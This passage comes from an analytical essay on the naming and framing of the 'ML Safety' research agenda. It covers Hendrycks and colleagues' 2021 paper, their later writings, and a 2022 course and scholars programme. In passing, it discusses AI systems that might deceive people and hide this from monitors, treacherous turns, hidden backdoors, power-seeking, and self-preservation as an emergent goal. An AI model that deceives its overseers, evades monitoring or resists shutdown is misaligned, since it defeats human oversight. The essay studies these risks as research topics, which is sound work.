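A reader who knew the alignment literature would still have recognized many of the ideas. Hendrycks and colleagues write that a future model might learn to deceive people, without malice, because deception earns it more human approval. If it could also plan well, it might hide the deception from its monitors. They compare this to Volkswagen cars built to evade emissions tests and to simulated organisms that "played dead" when they detected a researcher observing them. Alignment researchers had long worried that a powerful system would behave well only while people were watching.

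Another passage is about systems that break a large objective into smaller goals and then pursue the smaller goals for their own sake. The slogan for this, "intrasystem goals come first", comes from *Systemantics*, a 1977 book by John Gall on how systems fail. The claim that such goals can take over a system's behavior comes from a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and others on "learned optimization". That paper was well known in the alignment community, where people discussed learned optimization as a possible route to disaster.

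Hendrycks and colleagues mention self-preservation in part of one sentence, as an example of a goal that can emerge without anyone intending it. It can emerge because a system that no longer exists cannot achieve its other goals. They suggest that researchers look for settings where such goals appear, but they don't describe what might happen if a very capable system resisted being switched off, although this possibility is central to the case for existential risk.

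These passages include the technical problem but leave out the worst outcome. The stigma explanation predicts such omissions. Lack of space is a weaker excuse here than elsewhere, because one more clause would have been enough. Hendrycks, a co-author, later lent support to the stigma explanation by acknowledging on the Effective Altruism Forum that much of the paper's academic audience would not have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk.

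Even so, the main text contains proposals that no one would include merely to look respectable. In a subsection on "value clarification", Hendrycks and colleagues propose building systems that can "philosophize at an expert level", because people's values change and any objective fixed today may turn out to be mistaken. They want these systems to work out which objectives people would endorse after long deliberation. This is at least as strange as much of what the futurists wrote, but they turn it into something an ML researcher can measure. A first system could try to score well in the philosophy olympiad, a competition for school students, and another could predict how influential a philosophy paper will be.

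### The ratings in the appendix

Hendrycks and colleagues address long-term risk more directly in the appendix, where they list the kinds of risk that progress on each problem would reduce. They adapt their categories from a Department of Defense risk-management framework, replacing its personnel category with one for ML systems. The first three categories concern the near term: the reliability of individual systems, the organizations that operate them, and society and its institutions. The fourth, "Future Risks", covers the same three areas in the medium and long term.

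All twelve problems have a check mark under "Future Risks", more than under any near-term category. Nine problems reduce the risk that a present-day system will fail, eight help organizations operate one safely, and five help society and its institutions. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore saw all twelve as relevant to the long term, including the ones that might look like routine engineering.

They then rate each problem for importance, neglectedness and tractability, the factors effective altruists commonly use to decide which causes to support. The scale for importance has three levels. A problem is at the lowest level if progress on it "reduces risks of catastrophes". At the middle level, progress directly reduces the risk of potential *permanent* catastrophes, and at the highest level it directly reduces the risk of the more plausible of these.

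None of the twelve problems has the lowest rating. Adversarial robustness, which the main text illustrates with malware and copyright filters, is rated as directly reducing the risk of a permanent catastrophe, as is ML for cybersecurity. Anomaly detection and proxy gaming are among the problems with the highest rating. A "permanent catastrophe" is nearly what other researchers call an existential risk, so every problem on the list was judged by how much it would help prevent one.

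It is hard to call the paper a disguise, because Hendrycks and colleagues published the ratings in it, where anyone could read them. But they chose a milder phrase than "existential risk" and put it after the references, where a busy reader is least likely to look. A reader who stopped at the conclusion would have seen an agenda about reliability, misuse and badly chosen objectives.

The paper's scale for neglectedness suggests a different audience from the one that worries about extinction. A problem counts as hardly neglected if it is among the ten most researched topics at leading conferences, and as very neglected if those conferences consistently publish few papers on it. Posts on the Alignment Forum do not count. A subject that alignment researchers had discussed for a decade could therefore still rate as very neglected until ML researchers submitted papers on it.

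The strategy at the end of the appendix also includes recruitment. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend a "force of ready personnel" who can build safety measures into advanced systems, along with agreed protocols and partnerships between universities, companies and governments. They expect some of the problems they list to turn out to be less important than they thought, and conclude that success depends on a large and capable research community. A name that ML researchers were willing to put on their own work would help build that community.

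### Changes of wording between versions

Hendrycks and colleagues revised the paper four times, the last time in June 2022. They changed the names and descriptions of two areas. They renamed the fourth area from "External Safety" to "Systemic Safety", which makes its problems part of the subject. The old name could have suggested that they lay outside it.

Hendrycks and colleagues also changed how they described alignment. *Unsolved ML safety problems* (Hendrycks, 2021), an October 2021 announcement for general readers interested in AI, described it as "steering ML systems". The abstract of the latest version of *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* describes it as "reducing inherent model hazards". This change and the change of name to "Systemic Safety" may not have happened together, because an HTML copy of the paper has the new name but the old description of alignment.

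After both changes, the descriptions of all four areas are about hazards: withstanding hazards, identifying hazards, reducing inherent model hazards and reducing systemic hazards. The changes may have been only an attempt to make the list consistent, but they also moved alignment further from the language of the community it came from. Alignment researchers think of the problem as steering, or giving something a direction, while a hazard is something a safety engineer looks for in a factory. The new wording did not require any change to the contents of the section or the definition of ML Safety research.

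### Whom they cite

In a short section on related agendas, Hendrycks and colleagues name the work they see themselves as continuing. They begin with a 2015 article by Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark on research priorities for "robust and beneficial" AI, then turn to "Concrete Problems". They describe their own paper as "a revised and expanded collection of concrete problems", written with five more years of hindsight.

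The remaining three agendas also come from AI safety and alignment. One is *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, which Jessica Taylor wrote with Yudkowsky and two other researchers. Another, by Jan Leike and others, proposes to align AI agents by learning a model of what people want. The last is *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, by Andrew Critch and David Krueger. The word "existential" appears in the 2021 paper only in that title. In the main text, Hendrycks and colleagues describe the work as an extensive commentary on safety research directions that also considers multiple stakeholders. Their description gives no indication that it is about threats to human existence.

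Hendrycks and colleagues do not cite the engineers who had already used the phrase "machine learning safety". The first version of the paper lists more than two hundred references, but none by Varshney or Mohseni. Mohseni's survey had appeared only three months earlier, so they could easily have missed it, but Varshney's papers were already five years old. They had read about safety engineering in general, since they cite Nancy Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* and a manual on failure analysis. They may not have known that other people were using the phrase.

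The programme shared a phrase with Varshney, but it grew out of AI safety and took its boundaries from there. Varshney had treated fairness and privacy as part of safety. Hendrycks and colleagues list them with AI policy and ethics as related areas that they strongly support but do not cover, as "Concrete Problems" had done. Fairness appears once more, in the section on alignment, as a value that a system might learn.

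The closing lines of the appendix refer to problems and strategies that researchers had proposed "throughout ML Safety's development". This wording implies that ML Safety was already developing before the paper. Hendrycks and colleagues seem to be applying the new name to work from the previous several years, most of which its authors had called AI safety or alignment.

### Could an older name have served?

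The case for choosing the name "ML Safety" based on the field's content is strongest when the alternative is "alignment". Hendrycks and colleagues argue in their conclusion that a system with perfectly good objectives could still cause harm. An event unlike anything in its training could lead it to misgeneralize and pursue the wrong goal. An attacker could fool it or take control of the software that runs it. People could also use it for harmful purposes, and someone would have to notice. The paper compares its four research areas to slices of Swiss cheese, which all have holes but block most hazards when several are stacked together. If alignment is only one of those areas, its name can't describe the whole field.

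One could object that "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" makes alignment just one of four areas by defining it narrowly. Even under that definition, alignment has five of the twelve problems, more than any other area. The paper puts honesty and hidden deception under monitoring, but many alignment researchers would count both as alignment, and some people used the word for any technical work on preventing an AI catastrophe. On a wide enough definition, alignment would cover well over half of the list.

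The name "alignment" still would not cover the whole programme. A model that finds security holes in ordinary software and a malware detector that resists attack both have little to do with what an AI system is trying to do. A student who joined an alignment group to work on either would have had to explain the connection. The programme's four parts are therefore a good reason not to have called it "alignment", and this reason doesn't depend on anyone's fear of reviewers or stigma.

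Robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety all fit comfortably under the name "AI safety". Three of the five problems in "Concrete Problems" return almost unchanged in the 2021 paper. Negative side effects became unintended consequences, reward hacking became proxy gaming, and distributional shift became part of the problem of rare events. Traces of the other two remain in suggestions that systems respect constraints and that researchers find ways to check claims people cannot easily verify.

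The 2021 list adds a good deal to the one in "Concrete Problems," but a field can take on new problems without changing its name, and "AI safety" was already broad enough for these. "Concrete Problems" was about accidents and set aside security and deliberate abuse. Hendrycks and colleagues include attackers, hidden "backdoors" planted in a model, and misuse. They also include abilities that appear unexpectedly as models grow, such as the arithmetic that GPT-3 learned without anyone teaching it. There were no models like that to study in 2016.

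Later writers still used the older name. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) discusses both papers under the heading "AI Safety". It notes that "Concrete Problems" concentrates on alignment and robustness, while the 2021 paper adds monitoring and systemic effects and so has a wider idea of safety. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) uses the 2021 paper's four areas as approaches to one large problem, which it describes in terms of safety, security and robustness. It treats alignment as another of its ten problems. These writers found the division into four areas useful regardless of the name.

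Someone who favors the content explanation could reply that "ML", unlike "AI", restricts the subject to systems that learn from data and to research by people who build them. Hendrycks and colleagues keep to this restriction. They write that policy and governance will be essential to safety, but they discuss only "empirical ML research avenues" because they expect most of their readers to be technical ML researchers. Even in the section on systemic safety, nearly every suggestion is for something ML could do.

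The 2021 paper does limit itself to ML, but earlier papers had done the same without needing a new name. "Concrete Problems" defined its subject as accidents in machine learning systems and still had "AI safety" in its title. Taylor and her co-authors put both "alignment" and "machine learning" in theirs. Hendrycks and colleagues justify the restriction by who would read the paper, which is hard to separate from what would appeal to those readers.

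By 2021 many people understood "AI safety" to mean work on existential risk, so using that name for a paper about stop signs and malware might have misled them. This narrow sense did fit the purpose of Hendrycks and colleagues rather well, since they had rated all twelve problems by how much work on them would help to prevent a permanent catastrophe. But it did not fit the purpose that most ML researchers would have had in working on the same problems. Someone could improve an anomaly detector for a hospital and publish the result without ever thinking about extinction, and "ML Safety" was an accurate name for that work.

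### A paper without reviewers

It is unclear whether *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* was ever submitted for peer review, where the name "ML Safety" might have helped it. The preprint server's entry lists five versions but no journal or conference. The entry would not show a rejection, so Hendrycks and colleagues may have submitted the paper without success. The paper also has no experiments or new method, and ML conferences mostly want both.

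Like the readers of "Concrete Problems", the first readers of this paper could see on the title page that its authors came from Google, OpenAI and Berkeley. If the name "ML safety" was meant to win over reviewers, it was mainly meant to help other researchers get their papers accepted. A student with a new method for detecting anomalies could cite the agenda, describe the work as ML safety and submit it to a conference without defending any claim about human extinction.

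## What Hendrycks told alignment researchers about the wording

The appendix to *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* rates research problems by how well they would help prevent a "permanent catastrophe", while the main text discusses stop signs, malware and cobras. Dan Hendrycks explained the contrast in October 2021, a month after the paper came out, in the *Alignment Newsletter*, Rohin Shah's digest of research for people who work on alignment. Shah normally wrote both the summary of a paper and the opinion of it, but Hendrycks wrote both for this one. The issue was titled "Concrete ML safety problems and their relevance to x-risk", which put the new name next to the usual abbreviation for existential risk. Robert Miles read it aloud for the Alignment Newsletter Podcast as *Alignment Newsletter #167* (2021).

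### How to recruit a third of the field

Hendrycks began by saying that he and his co-authors had written the paper for ML researchers. He thought its problems would need thousands of people, far more than could come from the effective altruism community, whose members try to work out how to do the most good. He wanted over a third of ML researchers to work on safety, and the field to take the safety of AI at least as seriously as that of nuclear power plants. He later checked the 2021 NeurIPS papers by hand and judged about 2% to be related to safety, so he was hoping for something like a fifteenfold increase.

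Hendrycks did not expect an agenda about AGI alone to attract enough researchers in time. He also thought a field that ignored the risks it already faced was unlikely to prepare for unfamiliar ones. He planned to win over ML researchers with interesting problems rather than "alignment philosophy arguments", and to try to make work on safer systems prestigious. That plan needed work that conference reviewers would accept, although he didn't mention reviewers in his comment.

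A larger community would also make safety methods cheaper, so developers would be more likely to adopt them. Hendrycks expected progress to come from many small improvements, which a few "card-carrying x-risk researchers with the purest intentions" could not produce by themselves. On this argument, a researcher's motive for improving an anomaly detector doesn't much matter, because a method developed only to protect a hospital may later help to catch a dangerous AI.

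The history of adversarial robustness gives some reason to doubt this. In 2022 Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside published *Open Problems in AI X-Risk* on the Effective Altruism Forum, which revisits much of the 2021 list from the standpoint of existential risk. They noted that one paper on adversarial robustness had more than 10,000 citations, while the most cited paper on anomaly detection had little more than 1,000. Yet even in this crowded area they found the long-term threats underexplored, such as attackers with large budgets and methods that nobody specified in advance. Plenty of researchers had joined without thinking about extinction, and most of them had studied a simpler problem. The 2021 paper tried to correct this by asking for research on broader kinds of attack, which it could do without mentioning extinction. So an agenda can guide researchers who don't share the motives behind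 it, but someone has to keep providing that guidance.

Hendrycks was harder on the alignment researchers who read the newsletter. He warned that the field would not grow if they ignored near-term concerns or sneered at people whose work helped with both near- and long-term safety. He accused the alignment community of "textbook territorialism" and told it to welcome excellent researchers who didn't post on internet forums or subscribe to effective altruism. This comes close to accusing them of what Gieryn called expulsion, or keeping rivals out. Unlike the paper, the comment contrasts ML Safety with the alignment community, but Hendrycks used the contrast to argue for letting more people in. He called the larger group he hoped for the "ML Safety community", so he used the name at least once with readers he didn't need to reassure.

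Many safety researchers had worked on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards by trial and error. Hendrycks pointed out that most ML researchers work on other kinds of deep learning, for example with text or images, and he thought they could often study safety problems better there than in simple grid games or simulated robots. Here he comes closest to giving a substantive reason for "ML", since the term covers the methods of the whole field. But he doesn't make that connection himself, and "AI safety" would have covered deep learning just as well.

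Hendrycks said that he and his co-authors had avoided phrases such as "AGI" so as not to alienate readers, because research exclusively about AGI was "a nonstarter" for most academics and many researchers in industry. To prevent "needless dismissiveness", they had kept existential risk implicit, hinted at it, or written "permanent catastrophe". He added that he personally would have enjoyed discussing at length how anomaly detection could reduce existential risks.

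Hendrycks thought existential risk was a strong reason to work on anomaly detection, but he left it out because of how readers would react. The stigma explanation requires this kind of concealment.

### Two sets of reasons for the same problems

Hendrycks then went through the paper's problems and explained to the newsletter's readers how each relates to existential risk. For proxy gaming he wrote only "Obvious." The paper motivates "value clarification", the proposal for systems that can do philosophy, with questions such as how to distribute vaccines fairly, but in the newsletter he wrote that people might be committing a moral catastrophe now without knowing it, and that nobody should want to "replicate [it] across the cosmos".

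Some of his reasons use the alignment community's vocabulary. In a "treacherous turn", an AI behaves well until people can no longer stop it and then pursues its own aims. A "black ball" is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. The table compares the reasons Hendrycks and colleagues gave in the paper with those he gave in the *Alignment Newsletter* and, with Woodside, in *Open Problems in AI X-Risk*.

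| Problem | The 2021 paper | The newsletter | The 2022 forum post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anomaly detection | Warn the operators of hazardous systems; catch people who misuse a model | Detect deceptive or rogue AI, engineered microorganisms and black balls | Give early warning of rogue AI; scan hospitals for new pathogens |
| Adversarial robustness | Stop attackers from evading malware and intruder detectors | Stop an AI from exploiting errors in another system's model of human values | Provide the reliability that a safe superintelligence needs; help build a safety community |
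| Hidden functionality | Find planted backdoors, such as one that lets an intruder past a face scanner; find abilities the designers didn't expect | Help avoid treacherous turns | Uncover hidden behavior and predict treacherous turns |
| ML for cybersecurity | Protect ML systems and power grids from hackers | Keep powerful models from spreading, which may be worse than the spread of nuclear weapons | Block one of a superintelligence's fastest routes to influence; make war between great powers less likely |

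In every row, the technical task stays the same and only the failure it should prevent changes. The failures hardly differ for adversarial robustness, because the paper itself connects the problem with proxy gaming, and Hendrycks gave the newsletter's readers the page number. They differ more for anomaly detection, where the paper mentions nuclear power plants and cyberattacks instead of rogue AI.

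The paper also contains hints of the kind he mentioned. It mentions people who might use ML for "research on novel weapons" and there cites "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis", the article in which Nick Bostrom introduced the black ball. It describes some ML systems as "unsuitable for proliferation", a word that most readers associate with nuclear weapons. The section on backdoors calls for avoiding models that "take unexpected turns", which an alignment researcher might well read as a polite version of "treacherous turns", though Hendrycks and colleagues may not have intended this echo. A reader who knew the alignment literature would have noticed much that an ordinary ML researcher would have missed.

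Sometimes they took the same idea from a different source. Where alignment researchers spoke of "inner optimization" or "mesa-optimization", the paper quotes John Gall's slogan about intrasystem goals. Hendrycks told the newsletter that he and his co-authors had used systems theory because they expected others to find it more convincing. The 2022 post uses both terms in one heading, "Regulating Mesa-Optimizers and Intrasystem Goals". In a passage about stopping an AI from lying about its plans, the post also calls the idea of "faithful outputs" "a very easy sell to the ML community".

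The list of problems also changed with the audience. In the paper, which was written for ML researchers, power-seeking is one of two examples in a sentence about goals that might emerge unintentionally. In the forum post, "power-averseness" is the first problem under alignment, and Hendrycks and Woodside warn that misaligned systems that seek power "could permanently disempower humanity". They may have thought of new research in the meantime, since they said they were already working on ways to penalize and limit a model's power. But the audience may also have mattered, because power-seeking is the hardest problem on their list to explain without describing an AI that takes over.

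Alignment researchers and ML researchers could therefore use the same list for different purposes, as they had with "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". That paper gave every reader the same explanation, but Hendrycks prepared a separate one for each group.

### "Toxic words" and anonymous reviewers

The newsletter comment explains why certain words are missing but not why "ML Safety" is in the title. Hendrycks and Woodside came closer to discussing names in 2022, elsewhere in the forum series that includes *Open Problems in AI X-Risk*. They wrote that "safety" and "value alignment" were generally "toxic words" among ML researchers. They thought "safety" was becoming more normal because people associated it with uncertainty, adversarial robustness and reliability, which were respectable topics. In their account, AGI was not respectable, partly because the field had a history of overpromising,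 and many researchers dismissed superintelligence as science fiction. They also thought safety researchers had made themselves unpopular by complaining a lot and contributing little good research.

If this is right, "ML Safety" was an odd name for people who only wanted to avoid stigma, because it kept "safety", one of the toxic words. "ML reliability" would have carried less risk. But "ML" might have strengthened the associations that were making "safety" respectable, since robustness and uncertainty were already ML topics. That would be a sensible reason to choose the name, but Hendrycks and Woodside do not give it. They were describing the mood among researchers in 2022, some months after the paper appeared, and they acknowledged that their description rested mainly on Hendrycks's personal experience, because nobody had surveyed experts on AI safety for a while.

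The call for papers that they reproduced from NeurIPS 2021 is some evidence against them. It lists "AI safety" by name as a suitable topic, so the organizers of a leading conference were willing to print the older name in the year when Hendrycks and colleagues introduced the new one. The organizers put it under "Social Aspects of Machine Learning", however, along with fairness and privacy, where someone with a new method for training neural networks might not have looked. An officially listed topic can also still irritate a reviewer.

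Hendrycks and Woodside did discuss reviewers, mostly with approval. One habit of ML research they considered important was that researchers must convince anonymous reviewers of the value of their work. They knew the process was unreliable. In a 2014 NeurIPS experiment, two committees independently judged a tenth of the submissions, and one committee rejected 57% of the papers that the other accepted. Even so, they thought that young researchers needed tough comments from strangers, and that peer review worked better than "trial by upvote", presumably a reference to web forums where readers vote on posts.

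These remarks support the reviewer explanation only indirectly. Hendrycks and Woodside wanted safety researchers to do work that could pass review, but they never recommend choosing a name for that purpose. An author who believes that acceptance depends partly on luck has a reason to avoid words that might annoy a reviewer, but could write about anomaly detection without putting either "AI safety" or "ML safety" in the title.

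They called their own series "Pragmatic AI Safety", although they wrote it to promote research using ML methods on much the same problems as the 2021 paper. If "AI" had been inaccurate for this work, they could have called the series "Pragmatic ML Safety". They were writing for a forum where "AI safety" carried no stigma, which suggests that the choice between "AI" and "ML" depended at least partly on the audience. However, the names did not mean exactly the same thing, since "ML Safety" described a field of research and "Pragmatic AI Safety" described an approach, which also included avoiding research that makes AI more capable and paying attention to organizations and incentives. Hendrycks had also used "ML Safety community" in Shah's newsletter, so he did not keep the two names strictly apart.

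### How much weight the testimony can bear

Hendrycks's account of the omitted words is credible. He wrote his comment within weeks of the paper's release, so he is unlikely to have forgotten his reasons or invented them to answer later critics. He was also admitting something that did not flatter him, at least in the eyes of ML researchers.

Hendrycks also had a motive to exaggerate in the other direction. He wanted support from readers who worried about extinction, and they might have wondered why a paper on safety spent so much space on malware and stop signs. He could have made the existential motive sound stronger than it had been when he and his co-authors wrote the paper. The ratings in the appendix mostly answer this doubt, since they were already in the paper, and Hendrycks referred the newsletter's readers to them. He also said he had begun collecting ideas for the paper five years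 earlier and had needed about a year to rethink them after GPT-3, which suggests that he didn't write the list only to please conference reviewers.

It is less clear how far Hendrycks spoke for his co-authors. He wrote "we" when he explained the missing words, but "I" when he rejected philosophical arguments as a way to recruit people and when he regretted the missing discussion of existential risk. Nicholas Carlini had published well-known research on attacks against neural networks, and he could have supported an agenda on robustness because of that work alone. No public statement about the choice of "ML" has come to light from Hendrycks, Carlini, John Schulman or Jacob Steinhardt.

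Steinhardt announced the paper on the Alignment Forum with a text that had already appeared on his own blog and on the blog of Berkeley's AI researchers, including the pictures of strange road scenes and the example of the face scanner. In it he explained neither the name nor the connection with existential risk, although many of the forum's readers would have been glad to read about that connection. He is unlikely to have feared stigma there. The simplest explanation is that he reposted a finished text without adapting it for the forum.

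The comment therefore strongly supports one part of the stigma explanation, that Hendrycks and his co-authors avoided talk of existential risk because it would put ML researchers off. It does not show that they avoided the name "AI safety" for the same reason, because Hendrycks named the expressions he had avoided and "AI safety" was not among them. It is still natural to guess that they did, since people who weigh the effect of "AGI" on their readers have probably thought about the title as well.

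### Whether the omission was misleading

Writers often choose their reasons to suit their readers. An engineer may tell a hospital that a new detector will save lives and tell its accountant that the detector is cheap, and neither has reason to complain if both statements are true. The reasons in the 2021 paper were also true, since malware does evade detectors and unusual stop signs do confuse cars. Hendrycks and Woodside later wrote that they saw many motivations for each problem and did not consider all of them decisive. On that view, the paper gave some of the real reasons and left out others.

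Hendrycks's own explanation makes the case harder, however. He left existential risk out because he expected it to affect how readers judged the paper, and people usually want to know a fact that would change their decision. He would reply that dismissing the problem because of the motive would be "needless" and mistaken, since a method for detecting backdoors works equally well whatever its inventor believes about superintelligence. This is a good reply for a reader who only has to decide whether the problem is worth solving, but a weaker one for a reader deciding whether to join a community, because its leaders' beliefs affect where it will go next. The paper's appendix says openly that the field needs recruits, so the question matters for at least some of its readers.

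Hendrycks published the strategy under his own name on the open web, where anyone who searched for the paper could find it. He was equally open about the ML Safety Newsletter, which he launched the same month with *MLSN 1 ICLR Safety Paper Roundup*. He introduced it on the Alignment Forum as part of a "community building effort" and said he had designed it to be "palatable" to ML researchers. By *MLSN 9 Verifying large training runs*, his organization, the Center for AI Safety, had changed "palatable" to "accessible" in a nearly identical sentence. The new word implies only that readers might find the contents difficult, not that they might dislike them. In 2022 a notice for the *NeurIPS ML Safety Workshop 2022* referred readers to the 2021 paper for an overview of the research and to *Open Problems in AI X-Risk* for how it relates to existential risk.

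All these explanations appeared in places read mainly by alignment researchers and effective altruists. An ML researcher who found the paper on a preprint server had no particular reason to look there. Hendrycks was not running a secret campaign, since he published the explanations openly, but they did little to inform the ML researchers from whom he had withheld the existential motive. A careful reader could still have inferred it from the paper's appendix. For a technical agenda, this seems to be ordinary, if calculated, writing for an audience. A student who built a career on the agenda and only later learned what its lead author feared most would have more reason to complain.

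## The 2022 course, workshop and grants: existential risk discussed openly under the name

When Hendrycks and his co-authors published *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* in September 2021, they left existential risk implicit to avoid alienating ML researchers. In 2022, however, Hendrycks co-wrote a paper on existential risk for the same audience and taught the subject in a course called "Introduction to ML Safety". That same year, a workshop on ML Safety offered prize money to authors who discussed it. This openness suggests that Hendrycks and his co-authors had not chosen the name only to hide the subject. The US National Science Foundation (NSF), which began funding closely related research in 2023, described the research it wanted without mentioning existential risk.

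### A questionnaire for authors

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, June 2022) came out nine months after "Unsolved Problems". It gave ML researchers a guide to judging whether their own work would make an existential catastrophe less likely. Hendrycks and Mazeika wrote that much AI safety research aimed to reduce existential risk, but that the literature had no grounded discussion of risk and relied on "inchoate hazard analysis". They wanted to replace this with concepts that engineers in other dangerous industries had used for decades.

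One of these is a rough formula for risk, which adds people's ability to cope to the account in the 2021 paper's appendix:

$$\text{Risk} = \frac{\text{Hazard} \times \text{Exposure} \times \text{Vulnerability}}{\text{Ability to cope}}$$

People can often recover from a chemical leak, whereas extinction is permanent. Hendrycks and Mazeika conclude that the risk of an extinction event is "limitlessly great". This works better as an illustration than as a calculation, because a formula that makes every existential hazard infinitely risky can't help a researcher choose which one to work on.

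Their treatment of reliability is more useful. Engineers often count reliability in nines. A system that works with probability $p$ has $k$ nines, where

$$k = -\log_{10}(1-p)$$

so 90% is one nine and 99.99% is four. For most products there comes a point where the system is reliable enough. Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that there is no such point for existential risk, because a single failure is permanent. If a catastrophe could strike at any time with a constant probability, each extra nine would make it ten times less likely, and civilization would last ten times longer on average. ML researchers are used to working for smaller error rates, so this gives them a familiar way to think about an unfamiliar danger.

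The practical part of the paper is the "x-risk sheet", a questionnaire that authors can fill in for a safety paper. It has fifteen questions, seven with written answers and eight with checkboxes. Authors first explain how their work is intended to reduce existential risks from advanced AI. They also describe a future scenario in which it could prevent "the sudden, large-scale loss of life", and a way in which it might bring existential risks closer. The checkboxes mostly flag weaknesses, such as a method that companies would be tempted to drop because it makes their systems less capable.

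Authors can also claim indirect effects, such as cheaper safety features or a better safety culture. Hendrycks and Mazeika defend this by pointing out that modern accident analysis does not look for a single root cause. If researchers had to show that their work directly prevented a disaster, they would have to leave out much of what keeps dangerous systems safe.

Hendrycks and Mazeika filled in the sheet for five published papers, three of them by other researchers. One of these three describes a popular method for training image classifiers to withstand small malicious changes to a picture. In its sheet, Hendrycks and Mazeika rely on the 2021 paper's link between attackers and proxy gaming, and suggest that similar training might one day protect a learned measure of human values. They write as "we", as if they were the paper's own authors, who may never have had this motive. They also included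 doubts, conceding in the sheet for one of their own papers, on anomaly detection, that better detectors could help a totalitarian regime stay in power.

A researcher who followed the 2021 agenda could improve an anomaly detector without thinking about extinction. To fill in the sheet, that researcher would have to state the connection explicitly. Hendrycks and Mazeika were still careful with words. They write of "strong AI" and explain only in the last appendix that it means the same as AGI, a term Hendrycks had deliberately avoided in 2021. They also say that people often consider existential risk from AI improbable, with some estimates in the single digits over the next century.

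*X-Risk Analysis* is weaker evidence about the name "ML Safety", because Hendrycks and Mazeika call the field "AI safety". They divide it into the same four areas that the 2021 paper presented as ML Safety. An appendix lists twelve problems in these areas under the heading "Unsolved Problems in AI X-Risk", which is the 2021 title with the name of the field replaced. The course and the workshop both used "ML Safety" and discussed existential risk. This counts against a defence of the stigma explanation that the paper's wording could support, in which Hendrycks used "ML Safety" for papers that did not mention extinction and another label for those that did.

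### Drawing a line by method

In an appendix, Hendrycks and Mazeika contrast their approach with that of other safety researchers, which the 2021 paper did not do. They criticize researchers who try to design a completely safe AI in theory, using abstract models of what strong AI will be like. They doubt that "armchair theorizing" can foresee how a complex system will fail, and suggest that it may work no better than an abandoned attempt to design image recognition systems from applied mathematics. They grant that abstract philosophical work can clarify goals and uncover future dangers.

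This is boundary work in Gieryn's sense. It separates researchers who test their ideas on existing systems from researchers who mostly reason about future ones, though both groups worry about extinction. If "ML" in "ML Safety" refers to this difference, the name describes a research method.

Hendrycks and Mazeika also distinguish safety research from other ML research by asking safety researchers to show that a method improves safety more than it improves a system's general capabilities. A more accurate image classifier also tends to be better at detecting anomalies, for example, so a higher detection score may only reflect a better classifier. They recommend reporting a measure of general ability, such as accuracy on a standard image benchmark, next to the safety score.

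Some work that ML researchers called alignment might fail this test. Training a language model to satisfy its users can make it more capable in general, because users prefer smarter models. Hendrycks and Mazeika cite as an example a paper on training language models to follow instructions, co-written by John Schulman, who also co-wrote "Unsolved Problems". The test would be an odd choice for people who only wanted to please ML researchers, because it excludes some of the most popular work in the field.

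### A course with existential risk on its first slide

Hendrycks spent eight months preparing "Introduction to ML Safety", a free online course from the Center for AI Safety. Woodside, Hendrycks and Zhang (2022), in *Announcing the Introduction to ML Safety Course*, presented it on the Effective Altruism Forum that August. It has seven sections:

| Section | Lectures |
|---|---|
| Background | Introduction; review of deep learning |
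| Hazard analysis | Parts of risk; models of accidents; extreme, unprecedented events ("black swans") |
| Robustness | Attackers; black swans |
| Monitoring | Anomaly detection; uncertainty; transparency; hidden functions ("Trojans"); emergent behavior |
| Alignment | Honesty; avoiding power; machine ethics |
| Systemic safety | Better decisions; cyberdefense; cooperation |
| Additional existential risk discussion | Arguments for existential risk; possible existential hazards; safety and capabilities; human-AI coevolution; review |

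The course's first slide, quoted in a student's review, *My Thoughts on the ML Safety Course*, lists the analysis of existential risks among its four purposes. The introductory lecture gives an overview of possible existential hazards, and the whole last section is about existential risk. The announcement also connects the subject to a topic taught in between. Woodside, Hendrycks and Zhang write that they care about Trojans, functions that an attacker has hidden in a model, mainly because research on them may help to detect treacherous turns.

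Students could learn before they started that the course dealt with existential risk. In its public description, the Center for AI Safety's *Introduction to ML Safety*, the organizers promise technical topics "to reduce existential risks (X-Risks) from strong AI". They can't have expected the name to hide the subject from anyone who read the description or watched the first lecture.

Woodside, Hendrycks and Zhang also come close to defining the name. They describe the course's subject as "empirical ML-based AI safety" and exclude research that doesn't yet have an empirical ML component, even when they think it valuable. For a conceptual overview, they recommend Richard Ngo's course AGI Safety Fundamentals. By this definition, ML Safety is the part of AI safety that people can study by experimenting with ML systems. This is good evidence for the content explanation, because they were writing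 for readers who already knew the term "AI safety" and did not need a milder one. But the definition dates from the year after the name appeared, so it may not have been the reason for choosing the name.

The next announcement, in September 2022, used both names. The organizers offered an eight-week version with weekly assignments, and titled their post on the Effective Altruism Forum *Announcing an Empirical AI Safety Program*. The programme itself was called "Introduction to ML Safety", as was its page on mlsafety.org, which the post described as the website "for advertising". The names were compatible, but the organizers used "AI safety" when addressing effective altruists and "ML Safety" to attract applicants.

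### The summer scholars

ML Safety Scholars, a remote programme for undergraduates, tested the course that summer. *Introducing the ML Safety Scholars Program* (Woodside, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2022) announced it in May. Students worked through university courses on machine learning and deep learning before starting Hendrycks's material. Those who finished everything received $4,500.

In November 2022, Woodside reported in *ML Safety Scholars Summer 2022 Retrospective* that more than 450 people had applied. The organizers admitted just over 100, of whom 63 graduated and 41 dropped out. The readings included Joseph Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, and he was one of the guest speakers. The preparatory material was so hard that students spent only about two weeks on ML safety instead of the planned three.

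In an anonymous survey afterwards, 44 of the 63 graduates said the programme had made them think AI safety was a more important problem, and one said it had made the problem seem less important. All the graduates answered because they had to complete the survey to receive their final payment. Students who had dropped out did not take part. Woodside later thought he should have included more arguments against the case for AI risk.

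Most of the admitted students had probably heard about existential risk before they heard of ML Safety. Woodside and the other organizers had advertised on the Effective Altruism Forum, on LessWrong and through effective altruist groups, and he writes that only a "small group" of those admitted had no background in effective altruism. These figures therefore don't prove that students who came to learn about ML stayed because of existential risk, and they are little guide to how an ordinary ML student would respond to the subject.

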